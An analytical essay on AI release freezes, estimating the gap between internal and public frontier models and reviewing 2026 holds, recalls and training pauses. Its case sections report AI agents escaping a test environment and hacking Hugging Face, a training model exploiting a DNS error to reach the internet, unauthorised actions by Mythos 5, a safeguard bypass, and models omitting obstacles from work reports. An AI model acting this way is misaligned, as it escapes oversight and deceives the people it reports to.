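These growth rates come from released models, but g should describe the internal frontier. If developers always take the same time to release a finished model, the released and internal frontiers rise at the same rate. If that delay is growing, public scores understate how fast the backlog would build.

There is some evidence that unreleased models speed up AI research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes an 11-week METR investigation inside Anthropic, which covered three internal models that were better than any public one. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because it was using its own AI for research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the acceleration is clear only when these internal models are included.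 At twice the earlier rate, a one-year freeze would store up about 30 points, and a step the size of o1 would take about ten weeks.

This suggests that 14 to 15 points may be too low, but it doesn't yet justify using 30 instead. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed, and Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from the public report. One company can also improve faster than the frontier by catching up with it. In October 2025, Anthropic's best released model was about 3 points below the record in Epoch's list, and by June 2026 Anthropic held the record.

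### How lost revenue slows research

A developer can keep selling its existing models during a release freeze, but it loses the sales that new models would have brought, which leaves less money for chips and staff. It can still use the chips it already has, so research slows only as the developer goes without the computing power it would otherwise have bought.

The square-root rule in Gan's main scenario, where four times the computing power doubles research speed, gives an idea of the size of this effect. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. If a developer's research computing normally grows at that rate, the average value of r depends on how badly the freeze affects its growth:

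| Effect of the freeze on computing power | Six weeks | Six months | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 14 months instead of seven | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Stops growing on the first day | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

These figures leave out any change in how much help researchers get from their own models. But they still suggest that an average r of 0.7 over a year is a pessimistic assumption. Even a developer that added no computing power for a year would work at about three quarters of normal speed. The slowdown should be smaller at first, because companies order chips and sign data-centre contracts well in advance.

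Investors are more likely to make up for the lost sales if they expect the freeze to be short. If it has an end date a few months away, a finished model keeps nearly all its value to them because the company can sell it soon. If it has no end date, they may doubt that the company will ever earn anything from its research. New releases seem to matter to investors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* presented two releases in November 2026 as what the company needed before its stock-market debut. During a freeze, Anthropic could have shown investors test results but no new customers.

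Anthropic's record suggests that a company can give up some income without slowing down much. Its chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) that the company has often sacrificed revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, yet METR found that its research was speeding up. But Anthropic chose those sacrifices and could still sell new models, so its experience is weak evidence about the effects of a long compulsory freeze.

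### Lost data and staff

A release freeze also weakens another feedback effect that AI Impacts lists, the supply of data from users, whose conversations reveal faults that the developer's staff missed. People still use the old models during a freeze, so the developer continues to collect data about what they want. But it doesn't learn how its new models behave with millions of strangers, and its staff are too few and too similar to each other to substitute for those users.

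The loss should matter least in mathematics and programming, where developers can train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. It should matter more for work such as giving advice or writing reports, where success partly depends on what the user thinks. The loss also gets worse with time. Replaying past conversations to test a new model, as OpenAI does, works well when the conversations are a month old. After two years, users might ask the new model for things that nobody had thought to ask of its predecessor.

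A release freeze should hurt recruitment less than a training moratorium would, because researchers can still build and use the most capable models. Some may leave anyway if nobody outside the company ever sees their work, especially if a competitor is still releasing models.

### How much computing power a freeze would free

A freeze could also speed up research. New models attract customers, and the developer needs chips to serve them. Without new releases, demand may grow more slowly, leaving the developer more chips for research.

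In his scenario, Gan assumes that a lab uses half of its computing power to research stronger models, 5 percent for safety research and the remaining 45 percent to serve customers. He did not measure this split at any company. Under the same square-root rule, moving a tenth of the customers' share to research makes research about 4 percent faster, and moving half of it makes research 20 percent faster. If the lab stopped serving customers completely, research would be 38 percent faster, but the lab would have no sales.

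The gain would be larger for a company that uses a smaller share of its computing power for research. If research uses a quarter and customers use 70 percent, moving half of the customers' share to research makes research 55 percent faster. But such a company also depends heavily on its customers, and its existing customers would remain during a release freeze. A gain of a few percent seems more likely than any of the larger figures.

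A freeze may not even free up chips, because newer models are often cheaper to run. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced two models in November 2026 that give better results while producing less text. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026) reports that the smaller one, GPT-6.2 Sol, matched the score of September's GPT-6 Astra on a general index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, at $1.01 per task instead of $6.24. Prices are only a rough guide to the computing power a model uses, but a gap this wide suggests a real saving. A freeze that kept customers on the older model would tie up chips that the newer one could have freed, unless the rules allowed cheaper versions with the same abilities.

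Developers might also move staff from products to research. AI Impacts doubts this would help much, because it does not think product work takes much away from making models more powerful.

In a freeze of a few weeks, the developer still has its chips, savings and fresh user data, so r should stay close to 1. The benefit of moving chips to research comes early and then levels off, while the harm from lost sales and ageing data grows for as long as the freeze lasts. If nothing else changed, the backlog would grow a little more slowly each month, but AI-assisted research could make its growth speed up instead.

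A slowdown at most companies might not slow the internal frontier much, since it depends only on the leading developer. A company that can fund research from another business, such as advertising, might keep r near 1 long after smaller competitors had cut back.

### When only one company stops releasing

The backlog develops differently when one company freezes alone, as Epoch's scores show. On December 11, 2025, OpenAI set a record of 155.1 with GPT-5.2 Pro. In a hypothetical freeze, OpenAI releases nothing more for six months, and all developers, including OpenAI, finish their models on their actual release dates.

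By April 23, 2026, OpenAI would have had GPT-5.5 Pro in-house, with a score of 161.7, which is 6.6 points above the best OpenAI model available to its customers. The best public model from any developer would have been Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, at 155.9, so the worldwide backlog would have been 5.8 points. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. The worldwide backlog would have fallen to zero, although OpenAI's customers would still have been 6.6 points behind its staff. If all developers had frozen their releases in December, the backlog on June 9 would have been 7.4 points.

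A similar gap could have opened that autumn. GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Mynavi News. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then scored 60 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 62. If OpenAI had kept GPT-6.2 Astra in-house, its best internal model would have been 5 points ahead of its best public one, but the public could already use a higher-scoring model from Anthropic.

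If rivals keep improving at the normal rate, the world's backlog stops growing once they pass the frozen company's last public model, and from then on it equals the company's lead over them. If the company keeps a three-month lead, the backlog stays at about 3.5 ECI points however long the freeze lasts. But the company is likely to lose customers to those rivals, which would reduce r more than a freeze on everyone would. If r fell to 0.7, a three-month lead and the world's backlog would both be gone in about ten months.

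A freeze by all American companies lies between these cases. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. If that continued, the backlog would grow for seven months, reach about 8 points and then stay there. The lag may have shortened. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, with an ECI score of 157.3, which an American model had first passed only four months earlier. But Gan reports an AI Futures Project estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country's frontier stopped moving. Chinese developers might similarly take longer to pass the last public American model without newer ones to learn from, and the backlog could then reach 14 points.

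A rival's release removes the backlog only if its model is as good at the capability being withheld. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that as Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead on the Artificial Analysis index, OpenAI was restricting its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers. In testing, GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox. We can't tell from Claude Fable 5.2's higher general score whether the public could have used it to find the same flaws.

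## Release holds of 2026 and the gaps they opened

Developers held back finished models long before 2026. OpenAI had the full version of GPT-2 for at least about six months of 2019 before it let outsiders run it, and its staff had GPT-4 for six months before the launch in March 2023. In 2026, the US government stopped some releases too, and companies sometimes stopped training or limited internal use at the same time. We therefore can't tell much about the backlog from the length of a delay unless we also know whether training and internal use were stopped or limited.

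### Claude Mythos Preview

In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports Amodei's account of this delay. Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026. It announced Mythos Preview on April 7 but gave access only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. It made a Mythos-class model generally available on June 9, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. That was nine weeks after the announcement and about four months after the first such model existed. Amodei described a delay in release, not in training, and thought Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead because of it.

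In June, customers got Claude Fable 5. Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop* that this was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with classifiers (programs that screen requests) that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5, with some of these safeguards lifted, went only to selected cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. The public therefore got the model's general abilities, but much less of its ability in the fields that had worried Anthropic.

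Epoch's scores give a rough upper limit on the general gap. Fable 5 scored 162.5 on the ECI. If Mythos Preview was no better, it led by at most about 5 points in early April, because another American model had passed 157.3 in March. The gap shrank to less than one point on April 23, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7. So Anthropic's customers waited about four months, but the public could use a model nearly as good after two or three.

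The lead in hacking may have lasted longer. In June, US officials judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had capabilities similar to those that had made them restrict Anthropic's models. By October, according to Constantin, Anthropic was saying that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. These are judgments by interested parties, not test scores, but they suggest a lead of about four months over the nearest American rival and up to eight months over Chinese developers.

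### Two stops by the US government

On June 12, three days after Fable 5's public release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. It then trained a classifier to block the method. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1, 19 days after the order.

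The government's order differed from a release freeze as defined here because it removed a model that people already had and also restricted internal use. This is the only one of these cases in which the public frontier moved backwards. The drop was small, at most 0.8 ECI points, because GPT-5.5 Pro was still available. That supports Anthropic's objection on general ability, but it doesn't show whether the other models were as good at hacking.

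The delay of GPT-5.6 came from the same dispute. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had to postpone the full rollout and split it into restricted tiers. Perez adds that OpenAI complied under protest, and that the government's request rested on voluntary agreements, not on any law. Press reports he cites put the staggered release on June 26 and the wider one on July 9, so the public part of the delay lasted about two weeks. At the normal rate of progress, two weeks add 0.5 to 0.6 points to a backlog, too little for the index to detect.

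### OpenAI's training halts and GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Several partial halts followed. In August, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, then its newest model, but said it would eventually release the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. GPT-6 Astra came out in September.

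Anthropic had similar trouble. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes a wider reorganisation in which about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, pretraining researchers worked on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing new features. Axios also pointed out that neither company was stopping altogether.

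OpenAI's next halt began on September 20, when it stopped training its most capable models after a research model in training got limited access to the internet. The model had exploited a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that the model contacted an outside chatbot and that a second model, which OpenAI uses to monitor training, detected it. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counts this as the company's second pause in three months.

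OpenAI published its own account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on November 18, covering safeguards in research, internal deployment and external deployment. Citing this post, EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the halt covered evaluation as well as training. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the halt lasted 11 days. Training resumed on October 1, with the models cut off from the internet. Normal progress over 11 days adds about 0.4 ECI points, so the delay to the internal frontier was small.

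In late September, while this halt was still in force, OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what work it had done. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the November post states that OpenAI wanted more time to meet its safety criteria, which is compatible with those reasons.

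OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra and instead released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. For almost seven weeks, from October 1 to November 17, the company was training its most capable models while its customers still had September's flagship. This resembled a release freeze at one company. At the normal rate, a gap of that length would add just under 2 ECI points to OpenAI's backlog.

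It is harder to say how much better GPT-6.1 Astra was than GPT-6 Astra. If it scored between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, its lead over GPT-6 Astra was at most 5 points. Customers of other companies weren't waiting for it, because both Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 outscored GPT-6 Astra before the hold ended.

The seven weeks did not clearly solve the problem of models reporting poorly on their own work, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for holding GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* goes through the safety document that OpenAI published with the new models. The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which customers already had, on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This comparison doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6.1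 Astra.

### Anthropic's pause in November

On November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had taken three steps. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his descriptions of two. The company had "recently" paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. It had also limited staff use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring.

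The third step was to postpone pretraining of the next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

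Johnson's article gives six weeks as the length of the release delay, but Scripps News and Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* both describe the postponed pretraining and the paused releases as separate measures, as Amodei does. The release pause has no fixed length and ends when the classifiers reach the standard Anthropic wants. It was still in force on November 30, but was probably only a few weeks old, because Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 that month.

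While the release pause lasts, any improvement in Anthropic's internal models adds to its own backlog. Limiting staff use doesn't change the backlog, since the model exists whether or not staff can use it freely. The pretraining delay will slow the internal frontier, but only later, because a model that would have started pretraining in November would not have been finished for some time. Meanwhile, Anthropic can still improve models it has already pretrained. Business Today reports that smaller-scale research continues too, although Anthropic has moved dozens of people from its training and inference teams (inference means running finished models) to security, alignment and monitoring.

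Anthropic also began keeping each newly trained model that advances the frontier out of capabilities research for 14 days. These measures are not a general stop, and Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Why the public frontier kept moving

Three of the six cases combined a limit on release with some limit on training or internal use:

| Case | General release | Training and internal use | Length |
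|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Delayed, with access for partners | Both continued | About four months from February |
| Fable 5 | Withdrawn after three days | Training continued; foreign staff lost access | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Delayed and split into tiers | No known limit | About two weeks |
| OpenAI's September halt | Existing models stayed available | Training and evaluation of the most capable models stopped | 11 days |
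| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled in favour of a successor | Training stopped until October 1, then resumed | Nearly two months until the successor |
| Anthropic's November pause | New frontier models on hold | Next pretraining run delayed; staff use of one model limited | Still in force on November 30 |

The holds on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 come closest to the definition of a release freeze, but each covered one model at one company. OpenAI's September halt resembles a very short training moratorium at a single company. The Fable 5 case is best described as a recall. Anthropic's November pause combines a release freeze at one company with a delay to its next large training run.

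None of these holds stopped the public frontier from advancing for long, because other companies kept releasing models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro while Anthropic was holding back Mythos. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post on a minor news site. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. The autumn holds at OpenAI and Anthropic hardly overlapped. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 while OpenAI was still holding back its next flagship, and OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra when Anthropic announced its pause.

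We therefore can't learn from the year's events what happens when every developer stops releasing models at once, but they do show how large a gap can open at one company and how soon competitors close it.

### What insiders say about the gap

The strongest claims about unreleased models come from *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which Axios published on November 24. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. They described rapid gains in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research. Some thought the safety problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

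Mills has enough sources that the story probably does not depend on one disgruntled employee, but all of them are unnamed, and Mills gives no test scores. People who fear a release may also describe a model's abilities in alarming terms. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra only a week earlier, so anyone who spoke to Mills before then may have been comparing internal models with a weaker public one.

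The companies did not dispute the gap in the replies Mills reports. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Mills says people at both companies have discussed keeping all future frontier models internal, which would freeze releases with no planned end. Exame notes that neither company has announced such a decision.

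METR's study of three internal models at Anthropic is better evidence that a gap exists, because METR is independent of the company and had access to internal data. But the public report omits so much of the evidence that readers can learn little about the size of the gap.

### What unreleased models have done in mathematics

Outsiders can check some results from unreleased models. The most famous is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented the proof, which he produced with help from an unreleased research version of Claude. Exame reports that the communities around Lean, a computer language for checking proofs, and Mathlib, its library of formal mathematics, said they had verified it. Mills also credits an unreleased OpenAI model with helping to solve hundreds of mathematical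 problems.

A verified proof is much stronger evidence of ability than an anonymous remark. But it doesn't measure the gap between internal and public models unless somebody gives a public model the same problem, computing power and expert help. A company can let its own model work on one problem for far longer than a customer could afford. Alpöge's contribution matters too, since a mathematician can choose a promising approach and notice when the model is going wrong. The public also hears about a model's successes more often than its failures.

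Mathematics is one of the fields where AI has improved fastest, so these results are poor evidence that internal models are equally far ahead at writing a report or managing a project.

### OpenAI's internal measurements

OpenAI has published one direct, though partial, measurement of how its internal models compare with its public ones. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. He proposes the measure as a standard that all developers could use.

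Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training. It is the average of −log p over all the tokens in the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token correctly with certainty would score zero. If the logarithms are natural, a score of 0.91 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 40 percent, and 0.76 means about 47 percent.

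Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities OpenAI noticed at different scores. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could usefully reason in steps. Below 0.80, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. The company had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for over a year, and after it upgraded to a model at about 0.76, it began getting answers to long-standing questions one after another. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be.

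If this account is right, a small lead in the score can make a large difference to what a model can do. Suppose the public model scores 0.80 and the internal one 0.76. The internal model would typically give the correct token a probability only about 2 percentage points higher, yet it might solve problems that the public one never could. "Far more powerful" might then fairly describe a model that is only slightly ahead on the underlying measure.

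thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees a huge improvement on OpenAI's graph from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the company's next internal model. This is useful evidence because it compares public and internal models from the same company on the same measure. But the measure covers only pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was a much better model. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from reinforcement learning and other training after the pretraining stage. An internal model could therefore be further ahead than its score suggests, or less far ahead if OpenAI has not yet done that later training.

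The graph may also contain measurement errors. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about trends in AI, worries that its shape is an artifact of the method. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

### Why the same lag can mean a larger gap

The 2026 cases give a rough idea of how far public models lag behind internal ones. GPT-5.6 was about two weeks late, OpenAI's customers waited almost two months for a successor after GPT-6.1 Astra was cancelled, and Mythos-class models existed for about four months before general release. These delays were unusual, so the ordinary lag is probably shorter than the longest of them. But the two shorter figures leave out the time between when each model was finished and when its hold became public.

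If a company releases every model L months after finishing it, the backlog at time t is the progress that the company made in the last L months:

B(t) = I(t) − I(t − L) ≈ g·L/12

Here g is the yearly gain in capability at that time. The lag L can stay the same while the backlog grows, because g may increase, as METR thinks it has at Anthropic. The table shows how the gap in ECI points would change if the normal rate of 14 to 15 points a year doubled:

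| Lag | Gap at 14 to 15 points a year | Gap at twice that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | 0.8 to 0.9 | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| Seven weeks | 1.9 to 2.0 | 3.8 to 4.0 |
| Three months | 3.5 to 3.8 | 7 to 7.5 |
| Four months | 4.7 to 5 | 9.3 to 10 |

A three-month lag at the doubled rate would give a gap larger than the biggest step on Epoch's list, the 6 points from o1-mini to o1. Insiders could reasonably call a model with that lead far more powerful. A three-week lag at the normal rate would give a gap of less than one point, and "far more powerful" would be hard to justify unless those weeks had brought the model past one of Pachocki's thresholds. So if the ordinary lag is between a few weeks and three months, the insiders could be right without any company hiding a model a year ahead.

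The gap in time horizon between internal and public models can grow even if progress does not speed up. If the time horizon doubles every four months and the lag is three months, the internal model can do tasks about 1.7 times as long as the public one can. When the public model manages eight-hour tasks, the internal one manages tasks of about 13.5 hours. A year later, the public model manages 64-hour tasks and the internal one 108-hour tasks. The ratio is the same, but the difference has grown from less than one working day to more than a working week.

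OpenAI's models improved faster in 2026. The company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to AI doing some of the research. Whatever the cause, if models improve faster and companies take as long as before to test and release them, the models available to the public fall further behind the ones companies have internally.

The lag may also change. According to IT之家, OpenAI now requires "safety cases" (documented arguments that a model will behave as intended) throughout training, and expects its safety measures to slow releases. If testing takes longer while progress speeds up, both will widen the gap. Longer testing could also slow training, which would reduce g and make the effect on the gap smaller.

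### Why outsiders can't check

Measuring the gap requires giving the same tests, on the same date, to the best internal model and the best public one. Outsiders can test only the public one, and they usually don't know which internal models exist or when the developer finished training them.

OpenAI's figures help only a little with this. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that similar figures from other developers are not available. They would be hard to compare anyway, because companies train on different data and divide text into tokens differently. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its internal code, which competitors could not use unless OpenAI shared it.

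Both companies have begun to let independent evaluators work inside them. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture access to its models similar to what employees have. OpenAI agreed to its own version with four organisations on November 16, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months, with access to selected unreleased models. But the first assessments cover whether models behave as intended and whether the safeguards work, not how far the models are ahead of public ones.

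The evaluators also face limits on what they may publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for Apollo's conclusions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

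For now, outsiders mostly learn about the gap afterwards, from the companies themselves. On October 21, more than four months after Anthropic released Fable 5, Amodei wrote in a post that the first Mythos-class models dated from February.

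## What changes on the day a freeze is lifted

Even someone who knew the exact size of the backlog couldn't tell from it how much would change when a freeze ended. The overhang argument assumes an abrupt jump, but it matters what jumps. Four quantities could, and they behave differently:

| Quantity | On the first day | In the following months |
|---|---|---|
| Best model that exists | No change | Rises as research continues |
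| Best model the public can get | Rises by up to the whole backlog | Rises with each new release |
| Use of the new models | Rises as far as chips and prices allow | Rises as people and firms change how they work |
| Harm | Some misuse can start at once | Effects on jobs and institutions follow use |

Staff were already using the best model that exists, so any danger it posed inside the company was there during the freeze too.

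### What the public can get

If every developer freezes for a year and then releases everything at once, the public frontier rises by about 14 ECI points in a day, more than twice the largest step on Epoch's list. The claim of an abrupt jump is therefore correct for access.

However, customers may get less than the whole backlog. A developer might still be testing its newest model when the freeze ends, or it might release the model with some abilities blocked, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the model's classifiers to block many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. The classifier it added before the model's return in July also interrupted routine coding and debugging more often. Blocked requests still went to an older model, so customers gained nothing on them.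 A release could therefore raise the public frontier by 14 points in mathematics and by much less in hacking.

### Europe's delayed models

No population has lived under a complete release freeze, but Europeans have sometimes had to wait for models that Americans already had. The closest study of these delays is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the research organisation GovAI. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares when each model became available in the United States, the EU and the UK, and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay.

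Companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of the releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data-protection law. Other causes included shortages of computing power and missing language support.

These delays rarely kept Europeans from the best model available. People in the UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model on the ECI, and people in the EU waited only once, when the Claude 3 Opus web app arrived 71 days late while the model ranked first. EU developers could still build products on it from the first day, because Anthropic opened the API in the EU and the United States at the same time.

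GovAI's summary measures how long people waited, but it gives no figures for how many Europeans used Claude 3 Opus once the app arrived, or for any harm that followed. It therefore doesn't show whether either jumped when the wait ended. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, quotes John Lidiard, one of the study's authors, who wants policymakers to consider such delays when they design AI rules. His argument is about the drawbacks of waiting. Testing for a jump would require comparing usage in the EU and the United States before and after the app's arrival.

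Even that comparison is an imperfect guide to a worldwide freeze. Americans had been using Claude 3 Opus for ten weeks, so Anthropic had already seen how it behaved with the public. After a worldwide freeze, ordinary users everywhere would get the model for the first time on the same day.

### How quickly customers took up Fable 5

The return of Claude Fable 5 on July 1, 2026 provides some of the missing usage data. From the start, Anthropic let subscribers on most paid plans spend no more than half of their weekly allowance on the model, at first only until July 7. It extended the offer several times. Android Authority's *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (2026) reports that demand was higher than Anthropic had expected, so the company widened access as more computing capacity became available. From July 20, subscribers on the more expensive plans kept the model,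 with reduced limits. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*, those on cheaper plans got a single $100 credit and then had to pay for each use.

Demand was much weaker among businesses that paid by the token. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* (2026) reports that in the month after the model's return, Fable 5 made up 6 percent of the tokens that the payments company's customers bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of their spending on Anthropic's models. The sample leaned towards technology firms, so Ramp thinks the share among businesses in general was even lower. By late August, the share of spending had stalled at about 11 percent, according to Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026).

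Ramp blames the price, which was about twice that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is compatible with heavy demand from subscribers, who pay a flat fee and so have good reason to try the best model on everything. A firm that pays for each token will use it only where a cheaper model isn't good enough.

Cheaper models spread faster, and can apparently take a large share of a developer's business within a month or so. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also been held back, made up 25 percent of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from OpenAI in roughly its first month. Anthropic released Opus 5 on July 24 at half the price of Fable 5, and within weeks businesses were spending more on Opus 5 than on Fable 5, according to Ramp data reported in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026).

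Fable 5 was also only slightly better than models customers could already get. After a year-long freeze, the new models would be far better than anything on sale, so businesses would have more reason to pay for them. If several developers released in the same week, they would compete on price. Both effects should make uptake faster than for Fable 5. But the developers would have a limited number of chips to serve a rush of customers, and Anthropic's experience in July suggests they might badly misjudge how many chips they needed.

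### Switching to a new model

People who already use AI can move to a new model with very little effort. A firm whose software sends requests to a model may only have to change the model's name in a settings file, although a careful firm will test the new model first. Chatbot users may not have to do anything. Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* reports that in August 2026 ChatGPT passed one billion weekly users and OpenAI said it would make GPT-5.6 Luna the default that week for everyone on its Free and Go plans. A developer with enough chips can therefore give hundreds of millions of people a new model within days.

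People can still sign up for the old models during a release freeze, and each new user is one more person who can switch to a new model when the freeze ends. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and 1.2 billion about a year later, according to figures collected in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Growth might be slower without new models to attract people, but a year-long freeze would probably still end with more people ready to switch than it began with.

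AI agents increase the effect of switching to a better model. An agent carries out tasks by itself, often using programs the customer already has, so firms need to build less custom software around it. OpenAI's Dots, for example, uses a computer and connected apps to find information, prepare documents and write software. Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended Dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers in December 2026. If OpenAI gives such an agent a better model, the agent can take on harder tasks without new work by the customer. As agents spread, use is likely to jump more sharply at the end of a freeze than it would have in 2024.

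AI agents had not spread very far by the summer of 2026. In an August survey of small businesses by Goldman Sachs, only 18 percent of the owners who used AI were using agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026).

Many customers also choose not to use the best model. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that some companies make a cheaper model the default for all their staff. Frontier models such as Opus, Fable and Sol accounted for 45 percent of the tokens in Ramp's data, down from a peak of 53 percent in August. The investor Tunguz (2026) found that 84 percent of tokens on OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, went to models that were not state of the art. For these customers, the end of a freeze might matter mainly because older models would get cheaper.

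### How AI spreads through businesses

Firms that don't yet use AI have to do more than change a setting to start using it, and official figures show that they are adopting it gradually. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI in any part of their work. The share that had rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in late September and early October 2026, or about 0.7 percentage points a month, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 40.7 percent used AI by October, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026), which charts the same survey.

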